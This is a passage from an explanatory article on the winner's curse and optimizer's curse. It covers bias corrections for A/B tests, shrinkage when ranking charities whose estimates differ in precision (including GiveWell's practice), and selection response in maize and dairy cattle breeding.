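Cross-fitting works best when the two versions are tied. When they differ by σ, it is slightly better than the bootstrap for estimating the winner's value and much worse for estimating the best value. When one version is clearly better, both corrections make the estimates worse overall.

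Berman and colleagues reached similar conclusions by simulation. They split 20 to 100 simulated people evenly between two versions and repeated each experiment 20,000 times. They measured the gap between the versions by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes, and varied it from 0 to 1. To minimise bias, they recommend cross-fitting for both the winner's value and the best value at d = 0, and no correction for either at d = 0.8. At d = 0.2 and 0.5, they recommend cross-fitting for the winner's value and the bootstrap for the best value.

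The formulas contradict this advice only at d = 0.5. The true gap in these experiments is then between 1.6σ and 3.5σ, and the bootstrap should be less biased than cross-fitting for the winner's value too. The discrepancy may come from a difference in which version counts as the winner. Cross-fitting is exactly unbiased for the versions chosen using each half of the data, but not for the version chosen using all of it.

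Advice based on effect size alone is also hard to apply to larger experiments. With n people per version, the gap is d√n times the error, so whether a win is clear depends on n as well as d. The checkout pages differ by a d of about 0.03. With 900 visitors per page, the gap is about equal to the error and the score is worth correcting. With 14,400, the gap is about four times the error and the raw score is nearly exact.

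### Bias, variance and the choice itself

An unbiased estimate can have a larger typical error than a biased one. When the two versions are equally good, the winner's uncorrected score is too high by 0.56σ on average, but its variance is only 0.68σ², because the larger of two draws varies less than a single draw. Adding the squared bias gives a mean squared error of exactly σ². Cross-fitting is unbiased in this case, but its variance is 1.32σ², because it measures each half's winner with only half of that version's visitors. Removing the bias therefore increases the mean squared error by about a third.

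Berman and colleagues therefore prefer bootstrap corrections to cross-fitting when the two versions are nearly tied and the aim is a low mean squared error. They also note that a correction can make the estimate so variable that a company with an already well-tuned page can no longer tell whether a challenger is worth the cost of switching.

A shop that only has to pick a page needs no correction and can compare the pages using every visitor. The bootstrap changes the forecast but not the choice. Picking a page using only half the visitors would increase the shop's regret from 0.24 to 0.31 with 900 visitors per page, and from 0.002 to 0.023 with 14,400. The shop should therefore choose with all the data and correct the forecast separately.

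Berman and colleagues also ran a simulation based on data from Optimizely, a commercial platform for A/B tests. The simulation divides 5,700 visitors among two to ten versions. In it, 82% of versions have no effect, and about 63% of visitors do what the site wants. If all the versions were equally good, the formula would give an overstatement of 0.5 percentage points for two versions and 3.1 for ten, partly because each of the ten has far fewer visitors. In the simulation, cross-fitting had the least bias with few versions, and the bootstrap and Bayesian shrinkage became more competitive as versions were added. Picking the version with the highest raw score had the lowest regret for every number of versions.

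### Evidence from online platforms

Large technology companies run thousands of such tests and often add up the effects of the changes they launch, for example to judge a team's work over a year. According to *MUSE* (2025), a paper on the design of experiments with several versions, Lee and Shen (2018) examined in *Winner's Curse* how such a total becomes inflated when it includes only statistically significant results. Their method estimates the expected bias of the total and subtracts it. *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that the method can't determine how much of the bias comes from any particular change.

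Companies can't observe true effects, but they can check a result against fresh data. Deng and colleagues randomly split the users in each of 1,026 experiments by one product team into two halves. They selected the 168 experiments whose first half gave a fairly significant result (a p-value below 0.1). Because they had not used the second half to select experiments, its estimates were unbiased. These estimates were typically smaller than those from the first half, especially in experiments with fewer than twenty million users. The very largest effects shrank by a smaller proportion, which would not happen if true effects followed a bell curve.

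Near-ties are common on these platforms. Drawing on their experience with mature products, Deng and colleagues say that 70% to 80% of tests may have no chance of moving a metric such as revenue, and that another 10% could move it only very weakly. In one of their simulations, the 95% confidence interval around the uncorrected estimate contained the true effect in only 78% of tests significant at the 5% level.

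A company with hundreds of past experiments can use them to estimate the distribution of true effects, then shrink each new estimate as in the basic model. Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the winner's curse*, proves that if the company uses the correct distribution, the total of the shrunken estimates for the features it launches is unbiased, even though it selected those features on the same data.

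*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new users. The uncorrected estimates differed from the repeat results by 0.128% of the metric on average. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this difference by 12%, and a hybrid method, which shrinks large estimates less, reduced it by 21%. The repeat results also contain errors, which no correction can remove, so the improvement relative to the true effects was probably larger.

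The hybrid method sets the assumed variance of true effects separately for each experiment, at a quarter of the sum of the squared estimate and the usual variance. If the usual variance and the error variance are both 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate, so 2 becomes 1 and 10 becomes 5. The hybrid method turns 2 into 1.1 and 10 into 9.6. Ordinary shrinkage had pulled the real successes at Meta down too far, but it was more accurate in simulations where true effects followed the assumed bell curve.

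Shrinkage works for a company that tests many different changes and launches those that do well. Mudd and colleagues warn that it is not enough when a team tests a single change several times and reports only the tests that passed. The true effect is the same in each of those tests, and the estimate needs an explicit correction for the unreported failures as well as shrinkage.

All of these methods rely on an average over randomly assigned users being an unbiased estimate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that an evaluation can find large gains where none exist when one model chooses an option for each person and another predicts how well those choices would work. Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem, because models trained on separate halves can make the same systematic mistakes. In the paper's simulation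 of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could do better than a random one, but a standard evaluation still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%. After Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the teams behind these studies, one team re-estimated its gains without a predictive model.

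## Well-tested charities against speculative ones

When all scores are equally precise, shrinkage corrects the forecast without changing which charity is chosen. But evaluators often have to compare estimates of very different quality. Several randomised trials may support one charity's estimate, while another's depends on guesses about whether a campaign will change government policy.

titotal models this by splitting the thirty charities into two groups. The true values still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars in both groups. Fifteen "grounded" charities have errors with a standard deviation of 50, so λ is 0.8. The other fifteen are "speculative", with errors of 200 and a λ of 0.2. The expected maximum of fifteen draws is 1.74, which gives these averages for the highest-scoring charity in each group:

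| Group | Best score | True value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 194 | 155 | 39 |
| Speculative | 388 | 78 | 311 |

In ten thousand simulated runs, an evaluator who chose the highest-scoring charity overall picked a speculative one 93% of the time. About 70% of the choices between the top scorers from the two groups were wrong. The charity chosen this way saves 89 lives per million on average, according to the formulas for normal distributions. Ignoring the speculative group and choosing the highest-scoring grounded charity would save 155, and titotal's simulation also shows the number of lives saved nearly doubling.

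When all candidates were measured equally well, adding more always raised the winner's expected value. Here, adding fifteen candidates that are just as good on average lowers it from 155 to 89, because their larger errors tend to put one of them at the top of the ranking, ahead of the better-measured charities.

### Ranking by corrected scores

The remedy is to shrink each score by its own factor before ranking. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of charity i's error, and let λ_i = σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_i²). Once the evaluator has seen all thirty scores, the expected true value of charity i is

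r_i = μ + λ_i(v_i − μ).

Whichever charity i the evaluator then picks, its expected true value is r_i, so no rule can do better on average than picking the charity with the largest r_i. When μ is 0, this means ranking charities by λ_i v_i.

A speculative charity therefore needs four times the score of a grounded one to rank equally. For example, a score of 400 for a speculative charity and a score of 100 for a grounded one both become 80. When errors are large, λ is roughly σ_U²/σ_i², so errors ten times as large reduce λ by a factor of about a hundred. Below the mean, the correction favours the noisier estimate, so it isn't a penalty for uncertainty as such. A score of −100 becomes −80 for a grounded charity and −20 for a speculative one.

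In titotal's simulation, this rule picked a grounded charity about 90% of the time and chose the better of the two group leaders 75% of the time. The formulas give 93% for the first figure, which is also how often the raw ranking picks a speculative charity. The two percentages match because one group's standard deviation is twice the other's under both rankings, with the groups swapped. Raw scores have standard deviations of 112 in the grounded group and 224 in the speculative group, while corrected scores have standard deviations of 89 and 45.

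The corrected rule saves 157 lives per million on average, only about two more than ignoring the speculative group would. Many speculative charities are excellent, but the evaluation gives so little information about which ones are that it rarely justifies choosing any of them.

The same bias appears when errors vary gradually. In another simulation, the blogger gave each of thirty charities a different error, evenly spaced from 1 to 200. The top scorer had a median estimate of 321 lives and a median true value of 111. Ranking by λ_i v_i instead would raise the expected true value to about 160.

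### If speculative charities really vary more

Both groups had the same spread of true values, which may be unfair to speculative charities. A campaign to change national policy could do far more good than any programme that distributes medicine, or far more harm. Since λ depends only on the ratio of error to spread, a wider spread for speculative charities would partly offset their larger error.

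If the speculative group's true values had a standard deviation of 200, and the errors' standard deviation were still 200, λ would be 0.5. The best speculative score would average 491, and the charity with that score would be worth 245 lives on average, compared with 155 for the grounded winner. The two winners would be worth the same if the standard deviation of the speculative group's true values were about 150.

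An evaluator deciding whether to fund speculative charities therefore has to judge how much the charities differ in true value, because showing that estimates of their value are poor isn't enough to decide.

### If nobody knows which scores are noisy

The corrected rule needs to know which group a charity belongs to. If the evaluator sees only a score, the score itself is evidence about the size of the error, because very high scores come mostly from the noisier group. At a score of v, the odds that the charity is grounded rather than speculative are

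2·exp(−v² / 33,333).

The expected true value is then an average of 0.8v and 0.2v, weighted by these odds:

| Score | Chance that it is grounded | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 56 |
| 225 | 30% | 86 |
| 340 | 6% | 80 |
| 420 | 1% | 87 |

A charity that scores 340 is worth less on average than one that scores 225. As the score rises from 225 to 340, the estimate becomes more likely to be unreliable, and this lowers the expected value by more than the higher score raises it. This cannot happen with normal errors of equal size, but a mixture of small and large normal errors is not itself normal.

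*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example of a reversed ranking. True values are either −1 or +1, and errors are either −10 or +10. An option that scores 9 must then have a true value of −1, and one that scores −9 must have a true value of +1.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, apply the idea to people's success and ability. According to *A normative theory of luck*, exceptional success in their model tends to occur where early results strongly reinforce later ones. Early luck can overwhelm merit there, so the most successful people may be less able than those with more moderate success. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, find a related effect when performance is skill plus noise. The average skill of the survivors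 may rise at first and then fall as selection continues.

### Rules that need no prior

The corrected rule also needs a *prior*, which is the mean and spread the evaluator expects the true values to have before seeing the scores. A simpler rule subtracts a multiple of the error's standard deviation from each score and ranks by v_i − cσ_i. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues study this rule for options with normal errors of known size and non-negative true values from an unknown distribution. They credit Bax and others with showing that a small deduction improves on ranking by raw score.

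They then prove that both rules can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible one. Their example for the raw ranking has many options with no error and a few with enormous errors. One of those few almost always ranks first, and it is no better than a random pick. A deduction fails if some options have enormous errors and others have modest ones. If c is small, the options with enormous errors still rank first, and if c is large, the rule also rejects good options with modest errors.

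Their own rule draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the options, starting with those that have the smallest errors, and picks the highest-scoring option that remains. Applying it requires only the order of the error sizes. If at least a share c of the options have small enough errors, the rule achieves at least c²/20 of the expected value of the best option. When half of the options qualify, that guarantees only 1/80 of that value, so the result mainly shows that the rule can't fail completely. Dropping the noisiest half of the thirty charities, one possible result of the random draw, would give 155 of the attainable 157 lives.

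Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, reach a conclusion much more favourable to the raw ranking. They assume nothing about the true values and judge each rule by its largest possible regret. If all errors are symmetric, as normal errors are, the raw ranking's largest regret is within a constant factor of the best achievable, however much the error sizes differ. If errors can be asymmetric, the raw ranking can be arbitrarily bad by this standard too, even with two options.

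The two results are compatible because they use different standards. Suppose one charity is known to save 0 lives and another has an estimate whose error has standard deviation σ. Picking the second whenever its score is positive has a worst-case regret of 0.17σ, or 34 lives when σ is 200. A rule that demanded a higher score would do worse if the second charity were moderately good, and a chooser who assumes nothing about true values must guard against that possibility. Knowing that differences of several hundred lives are rare justifies a heavier discount.

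### What if the prior is wrong?

Smith and Winkler hold that corrected scores need no further adjustment for selection, because each one is already the average true value given all the scores the evaluator has seen. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes this reason, which Smith and Winkler call "proper conditioning".

The argument requires the evaluator's prior to match the distribution from which the true values came. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the guarantee fails otherwise, and that an ignorant analyst's prior is generally wider than the true distribution, which leaves some of the overstatement in place. As a remedy, Smith and Winkler suggest a *hierarchical* prior, in which the evaluator treats the mean and spread as uncertain too and estimates them along with the true values.

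The charity model shows how much a wrong prior can cost. Here the true spread is 100 in both groups, but the evaluator assumes a different figure for all thirty charities:

| Assumed spread | Best grounded, corrected | Best speculative, corrected | Speculative charity picked | Forecast for the pick | True value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97 | 23 | under 1% | 97 | 155 |
| 100 (correct) | 155 | 78 | 7% | 157 | 157 |
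| 200 | 183 | 194 | 55% | 222 | 133 |
| No correction | 194 | 388 | 93% | 392 | 89 |

If the evaluator assumes a spread of 200, the average speculative winner overtakes the average grounded one, 194 to 183, so the evaluator usually chooses the speculative charity instead. This saves 24 fewer lives per million than using the correct prior, but 44 more than making no correction. Assuming too small a spread makes the forecast less accurate but hardly affects the choice.

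An evaluator who assumes too small a spread will be too sceptical of the speculative charities if they really do vary more, and will tend to choose a charity that saves fewer lives. If their true spread were 200 and the evaluator assumed 100 for every charity, the chosen charity would save about 190 lives per million, compared with about 250 under the correct prior.

The corrected score also depends on the prior mean, which gets four fifths of the weight for a speculative charity with a λ of 0.2. If the evaluator assumes that the average speculative charity saves 100 lives instead of none, the corrected score for a raw score of 388 rises from 78 to 158, which is enough to overtake the grounded winner.

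### Chris Smith's objection

Chris Smith, who led work on the main cost-effectiveness analyses at the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks evaluators usually can't know the prior. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts that the Bayesian correction may be excellent for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of the results. He calls it "unworkable" for most philanthropic decisions, because nobody has measured the results of comparable programmes and many of the causes are new.

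Smith borrows the term *wrong-way reduction* from David Chapman for a solution that replaces a hard problem with an even harder one. Here the hard problem is judging an uncertain estimate, and the solution requires a distribution of true values that nobody has observed. People can always make up numbers, but Smith doubts that these should be treated as knowledge. For example, his first guess at the chance of whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a human brain) in his lifetime is 1 in 10,000. He then changes it to 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

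Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had proposed using intuition as the prior, since people's gut feelings draw on more information than they can write down. Smith agrees that intuitions deserve weight, but he sees this as ordinary critical thinking and objects to calling it a Bayesian adjustment. He later clarified that he has no objection to Bayesian methods in the abstract and doubts only that many real problems can be quantified well enough for them.

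The charity model supports part of this objection. An evaluator who knows the size of the errors can estimate the variance of true values by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores. For grounded charities, that is 12,500 − 2,500 = 10,000, which gives a standard deviation of 100. With only fifteen charities, the estimated score variance has a standard error of about 4,700, so the estimated standard deviation of true values would typically fall between about 73 and 121, which is accurate enough to be useful.

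For speculative charities, the estimated variance of the true values is 50,000 − 40,000 = 10,000, with a standard error of about 19,000, so the estimate would be negative about a third of the time. The correction matters most for this group, but the data provide almost no information about how large it should be.

With many more options, the scores can supply the correction themselves. A commenter on titotal's post recommends the Tweedie correction, which uses the slope of the distribution of scores. If f(v) is the height of that distribution at v, then for normal errors

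E[U | V = v] = v + σ_ε² · (d/dv) ln f(v).

The formula holds for any distribution of true values. When they are normal, the slope of ln f is −(v − μ)/s², where s² is the variance of the scores, and the formula becomes μ + λ(v − μ) again. The evaluator still needs σ_ε and enough scores to estimate the slope. A foundation comparing fifteen new causes lacks these, unlike a technology company with thousands of past experiments.

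The size of the errors is also hard to estimate. Independent teams could assess the same charities, but their disagreements would reveal only the errors they don't share. An optimistic assumption common to all the estimates of speculative charities would remain hidden, and it would raise the estimates for that whole group relative to the well-tested ones.

Even so, evaluators don't avoid the problem by refusing to state a prior. As the assumed spread of true values grows, every λ approaches 1, so ranking by raw scores gives the same result as assuming that true values could differ without limit. That strong assumption led to the worst choice in the table. Replacing the estimates with gut feelings doesn't help either because, as titotal points out, these also contain errors, probably larger ones.

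Smith advises evaluators to look at an opportunity through several models, consult experts who think differently, favour programmes whose results can be measured soon, and learn more about the subject. He doesn't recommend the raw ranking and offers no formula, but some of his advice has a direct equivalent in the normal model. For example, averaging two independent assessments of a speculative charity reduces the error from 200 to 141 and raises λ from 0.2 to 0.33.

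Karnofsky also favours *cluster thinking*, which uses several models. Each perspective counts towards the decision, but an uncertain one gets little weight however large the benefits it predicts. A reply in the discussion of titotal's post disputes the evidence for this, since successful forecasters average the predictions of several models rather than combining the decisions each would support. If a funder averages the predictions and then maximises expected value, one model's extreme prediction can still determine the decision.

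### GiveWell's adjustments

GiveWell, which directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse. It explains why in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, and titotal describes the same policy in 2026. GiveWell estimates each programme's cost-effectiveness as a multiple of the value of giving people cash, and its best guesses are the most important factor in deciding what to fund.

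GiveWell's main defence is to correct the inputs before they enter the model. One study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13, which leaves 1.3%, because no other study has replicated the result and the effects on intermediate outcomes such as years of schooling were too small to make a 10% rise plausible. It multiplies the measured effect of vitamin A supplements by 0.74, and leaves the effect of seasonal malaria medicine almost unchanged because several good trials agree.

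These multipliers resemble λ. If the prior mean for an effect is zero, a multiplier of 0.13 is right when the error's standard deviation is 2.6 times the spread of plausible effects, and 0.74 is right when it is about 0.6 times the spread. GiveWell sets its multipliers by judgement instead of calculating them this way. It argues that people have better intuitions about a plausible effect on income than about a plausible cost-effectiveness for a whole programme. It also says that a formal approach would take a lot of time, remain subjective and make its spreadsheets harder for outsiders to follow.

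Noah Haber, one of the winners of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed a different safeguard. GiveWell would describe each input by a range of possible values, simulate the resulting cost-effectiveness many times, and rank programmes by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th. GiveWell objects that this would correct its estimates twice, since the inputs already reflect its considered beliefs. It would rather remove its adjustments and shrink the final estimates towards a prior than use a fixed percentile.

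Using a fixed percentile can also correct too little in the charity model. The 20th percentile of a normal distribution lies 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, so Haber's rule applied to raw scores is a linear deduction with c = 0.84. It lowers the best grounded score from 194 to 152 and the best speculative score from 388 to 220, so the evaluator still usually picks the wrong charity. The average best scores of the two groups become equal only at about the 10th percentile, and a different mix of errors would require a different percentile.

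An explicit Bayesian correction can change GiveWell's ranking of charities. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* applied a normal prior to simulated estimates for GiveWell's top charities, and New Incentives, a vaccination charity, fell from second place to fourth. It fell only to third when the calculation included a quarter of the uncertainty, and stayed second with an eighth. Understating every error by the same proportion can therefore change the ranking. The author calls the method rough and no longer endorses all of the post's arguments. GiveWell's complaint about double correction also applies, because the estimates already included its adjustments.

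titotal agrees that the deworming factor and a separate correction for the optimizer's curse would overlap, but suspects, without being certain, that GiveWell's approach still favours uncertain programmes. GiveWell judges each programme separately, and one may remain much more uncertain than another after equally careful scrutiny. In the normal model, that alone is no reason for a further discount. A grounded charity with a score of 100 and a speculative one with a score of 400 both have an expected value of 80, although the remaining standard deviation is 45 for the first and 89 for the second. A funder who only wants to save as many lives as possible on average should be indifferent between them. The suspicion is justified only if GiveWell's adjustments are too small for the noisier programmes.

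GiveWell admits that it can't tell whether they are, because it doesn't observe the true effect of deworming or of most other inputs. It has also found cases where it was not sceptical enough. In its model, data on insecticide resistance largely determined which countries looked best for distributing bed nets, and it now thinks the data were probably mostly noise. It planned to apply its adjustments more consistently and to publish ranges for key inputs. For a bed-net campaign in Uganda, a simplified version of its model gives a best guess of 18 times the value of cash, with a one-in-four chance that the true figure is below 7.

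GiveWell also runs a fund limited to programmes backed by many randomised trials, and titotal thinks this restriction avoids most of the problem. In the model of thirty charities, it saves about two fewer lives per million than the ideal correction, as long as speculative charities don't vary much more in true value than well-tested ones.

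## Breeding from the animals and plants that score highest

Unlike GiveWell, breeders can check their shrinkage factors within a generation by measuring the offspring. They also breed from every animal or plant that scores above a cut-off, unlike a funder who picks one charity, and then repeat the process with the next generation.

### The breeder's equation

A farmer who wants heavier sheep can weigh every animal accurately, but a ewe may be heavy because she grazed on good pasture, which her lambs do not inherit. She passes on her *breeding value*, which *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) describes as the expected performance of offspring. Breeders scale it so that the offspring of two parents have, on average, the mean of the parents' breeding values.

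In the model, breeding value is U and the animal's own measured performance is V. The error is everything else that affected the measurement, so a perfectly accurate scale would not remove it. It includes feed, weather, disease and some effects of the animal's own genes. A gene's effect can depend on the variant it is paired with or on genes elsewhere in the genome, and reproduction breaks up these combinations.

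The shrinkage formula holds at every score, so it also holds for the average of all scores above a cut-off c:

E[U | V > c] − μ = λ(E[V | V > c] − μ).

The left side is the gain that the selected parents pass on, written R. The bracket on the right is their average lead in measured performance, the *selection differential* S. Breeders call λ the *heritability*, h², and the result is the breeder's equation:

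R = h²S.

The equation assumes that both parents come from the selected group. If only the fathers do, the gain is half as large. Galton found that sons deviate from the average height by a third as much as their fathers, which therefore implies a heritability of about two thirds. Hill reports estimates of about 80% for human height.

The size of S depends on how strictly the breeder selects. The statistician William Cochran set out the theory of selection above a cut-off in 1951. If a fraction p of the animals exceed a cut-off x standard deviations above the mean, those animals score on average φ(x)/p standard deviations above the mean. The slope of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so the area under xφ(x) beyond the cut-off is φ(x), and dividing by p gives the average. This average is the *selection intensity*, i. For the top 10%, x is 1.28 and i is 1.755.

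Suppose breeding values have a variance of 25 and errors a variance of 75. Measured performance then has a standard deviation of 10 and a heritability of 0.25. If a breeder keeps the top 10%, these parents score an average of 17.5 points above the mean, and their offspring are on average 4.4 points better than the previous generation.

If the error variance doubles to 150, the selected parents' measured lead rises to 23.2 points, but the gain falls from 4.4 to 3.3. The loss is only a quarter because R equals i·σ_U²/s, and s, the standard deviation of measured performance, rises only from 10 to 13.2. To get back to 4.4, the breeder would have to keep about the top 2.6% instead of the top 10%.

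### Why the second round gains less

The selected parents vary less than the population they came from. *Response to genomic selection* gives the fractional reduction in the variance of their scores as k = i(i − x), which is usually between 0.7 and 0.9 and is 0.83 in the example. Only a quarter of the variance in scores is heritable, so the variance of breeding values falls by a quarter of 0.83, or about 21%, from 25 to 19.8.

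The offspring recover part of the lost genetic variance. In an unselected population, half of the genetic variance lies between families and half within them, because each parent passes on a random half of its genes. Selection doesn't stop this shuffling, which still contributes 12.5. Differences between pairs of parents contribute 9.9, half of the variance of 19.8 among the selected parents, so the next generation has a genetic variance of 22.4 and a heritability of 0.23. Selecting the top 10% again produces a gain of 4.0. The third round gains 3.9, and later rounds settle at about 3.8.

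Geneticists call this early drop the *Bulmer effect*. The calculation assumes infinitely many genes, each with a tiny effect, so gains of 3.8 would continue for ever. Real populations have a finite number of genes and parents. Some gene variants become universal, others disappear, and relatives mate, all of which reduces the variance further.

In the simulations of *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, genetic variance fell by more than 20% in the first three generations, mostly through the Bulmer effect. After fifty generations, about 40% of the variance remained if breeders had selected on each animal's own performance, but only about 20% to 25% remained if they had used more accurate methods, which also use pedigrees or DNA. So a more accurate proxy increases the gain per generation but uses up the variance faster.

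### A century of selection in maize

A geneticist can test the breeder's equation by estimating heritability from the resemblance between relatives and comparing it with the *realised heritability*, which is the response achieved divided by the selection differential. Hill reports that a classic study by Clayton and colleagues found good agreement, while Sheridan later found that predicted and actual responses often differed widely. Hill thinks Sheridan made too little allowance for chance variation in both the predictions and the responses. In Hill's own work with mice, the predictions fitted rather poorly for feed intake in one line and excellently for another line whose body fat changed fourfold.

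The longest-running evidence comes from the University of Illinois, where C. G. Hopkins began selecting maize for oil and protein content in 1896. He started four strains from a single variety, one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews more than a hundred generations of the experiment. For most of the experiment, the breeders kept about one ear in five.

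At generation 65, researchers estimated the genetic variance in each strain and predicted the gain from one more round of selection. The predictions were similar to the previous average gain per generation. This is weaker support than it seems, because it compares the predictions with past gains, and the low-oil strain made almost no progress after generation 65.

| Oil strain | Generations | Change per generation (g/kg) | Realised heritability |
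|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0–9 | +2.2 | 0.50 |
| High | 59 onwards | +1.6 | 0.08 |
| Low | 0–9 | −2.1 | 0.50 |
| Low | 59–88 | −0.1 (not significant) | 0.08 |

In the high-oil strain, heritability fell to a sixth of its early value, but the gain fell by only about a quarter. By the breeder's equation, the selection differential must have grown from about 4 g/kg to about 20 g/kg. This is plausible because in the first few decades selection for high oil had already widened the differences between ears, while selection for low oil had narrowed them. The high-oil and low-oil strains later had the same heritability but very different gains, so heritability alone is a poor guide to how much progress is still possible.

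Repeated selection also took the maize far beyond anything in the original field. By generation 70, the high-oil plants used for crosses contained 166 g/kg of oil, compared with 47 at the start, a rise of roughly 29 of the original standard deviations. Choosing the best of a million ears of the original variety would have gained about 4.9 standard deviations in measured oil content, and less in breeding value. Each round of mating created combinations of genes that no plant in the original population had.

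Dudley concludes that progress was much greater than anyone could have predicted from the first population. One explanation is that at least several dozen genes affect oil content and that the favourable variants were rare. A gene contributes most to the variance when its variants are equally common, so variation increases at first as selection makes a rare variant more common. New mutations may also have helped, and so may changes in some genes' effects as the rest of the genome changed.

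The gain also depended on the environment. When the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the gain in the high-protein strain rose from 1.4 to 2.6 g/kg per generation, and its realised heritability rose from 0.07 to 0.12. The fertiliser presumably allowed plants with the best genes for protein to show their advantage.

Other populations stop responding much sooner. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* describes fruit flies that researchers selected for high or low resistance to alcohol. Realised heritability was about 0.07 to 0.08 over the first 25 generations. By the end of that period, the resistant flies withstood alcohol for about 18 minutes, compared with 3 for the sensitive ones. Both groups barely responded to selection over the next ten generations.

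### Errors correlated with the target

So far, the error has been independent of true value. Suppose instead that the two have a correlation of ρ and are jointly normal, which also rules out errors whose size depends on the true value. Subtract from U the multiple b of V that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with V. This multiple is

b = Cov(U, V) / Var(V).

For jointly normal quantities, uncorrelated means independent, so the remainder has the same average at every score. Expected true value therefore still follows a straight line, with slope b instead of λ. Since V = U + error,

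b = (σ_U² + ρσ_Uσ_ε) / (σ_U² + σ_ε² + 2ρσ_Uσ_ε).

With a spread of 1 and an error standard deviation of 2, selecting the top 10% gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Slope b | Lead in score | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| −0.25 | 0.13 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.33 | 2.4 | −0.8 |

When the correlation is below −0.5, the chooser would do better picking at random, and stricter selection makes the result worse. This happens even though every quantity is normally distributed, so normal error does not make a proxy safe to optimise.

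The slope becomes negative when ρ is below −σ_U/σ_ε. No correlation can be lower than −1, so this can happen only if the errors vary more than the true values do. When the errors are small, a negative correlation can make scores understate how far options are from average in true value. If σ_U is 1, σ_ε is 0.5 and ρ is −0.8, the slope is 1.33, and an option that scores one point above average is worth 1.33 points more than average.

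### Milk and fertility in dairy cattle

A proxy that leaves out something the chooser cares about often has correlated errors. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture introduced an index for ranking dairy cattle that counted only milk and fat. Cows must calve to produce milk, so farmers also need them to conceive, but the department published no fertility evaluations until 2003.

Between 1964 and 2004, the annual milk yield of American Holsteins rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and the cows came to need about 30 days longer to conceive. From 1964, the University of Minnesota kept an unselected line of Holsteins under the same management as a line selected for milk. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, report that yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the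 national trends. This is strong evidence that selection caused the decline in fertility, because better feeding or more crowded barns would have affected both lines.

Ma and colleagues also compared the animals' DNA. In regions that selection had changed and that contained known fertility genes, variants that raised milk yield tended to lower fertility, more so than in the genome as a whole. Some harmful variants may have spread only because they lay close to variants that raised yield.

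VanRaden and Seykora (2003), in *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit*, put the genetic correlation between milk and fertility at −0.35. They measured fertility by the daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of cows available for breeding that become pregnant in each 21-day period. If breeders select on milk alone, each standard deviation of genetic progress in milk lowers fertility by 0.35 of a genetic standard deviation. At that rate, the progress in milk yield during the 1990s should have caused a genetic decline in the pregnancy rate of about 1.4 percentage points. VanRaden (2004), in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, reports an actual decline of 1.0.

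The farmer's real target is profit, and selection for yield did not reduce it. Write M for the value of a bull's genes for protein and F for the value of his genes for fertility, and suppose a breeder wants M + F but ranks bulls by M. The error is −F, and the slope is

b = 1 + r·σ_F/σ_M,

where r is the genetic correlation between the two traits. In the figures of VanRaden and Seykora, one standard deviation of protein is worth about $120 over a daughter's lifetime and one of fertility about $24, with a correlation of −0.34. The slope is then 0.93, so each dollar gained through protein brings 7 cents of losses through fertility. This leaves out the cost of replacing infertile cows early, which the index counts under the length of a cow's productive life. In herds where all cows calve in the same season, fertility may matter three times as much, and the slope would be about 0.8. It would become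 negative only if differences in fertility were worth nearly three times as much as differences in protein.

### Adding fertility to the index

Fertility looked hard to select for because its heritability is only 0.04, compared with 0.30 for milk. But breeders judge a bull by his daughters, and averaging over many daughters reduces the error. A daughter inherits half of her father's breeding value, which accounts for a quarter of the genetic variance. With n daughters, the shrinkage factor for the bull is

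n / (n + (4 − h²)/h²).

About 110 daughters with one record each give a factor of 0.90 for milk and 0.53 for fertility. VanRaden and Seykora use nearly the same figures, 90% and 55%, in their worked example of a Holstein's evaluation.

The decline slowed before fertility was added to the index. In 1994, the department added productive life, which has a genetic correlation of 0.59 with fertility, and VanRaden and Seykora report that the genetic decline stopped in 1995. In 2003, fertility received 7% of the total weight. The correlation between a bull's fertility evaluation and his place in the index rose from 0.00 to 0.15, and VanRaden expected a genetic improvement of 1.0 percentage point per decade. The change slightly slowed progress in milk and protein.

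The revision changed little for profit as a whole. The new index had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one, and VanRaden expected 2% more progress, worth $5 million a year nationally. So an index can measure profit almost correctly and still fail to improve fertility.

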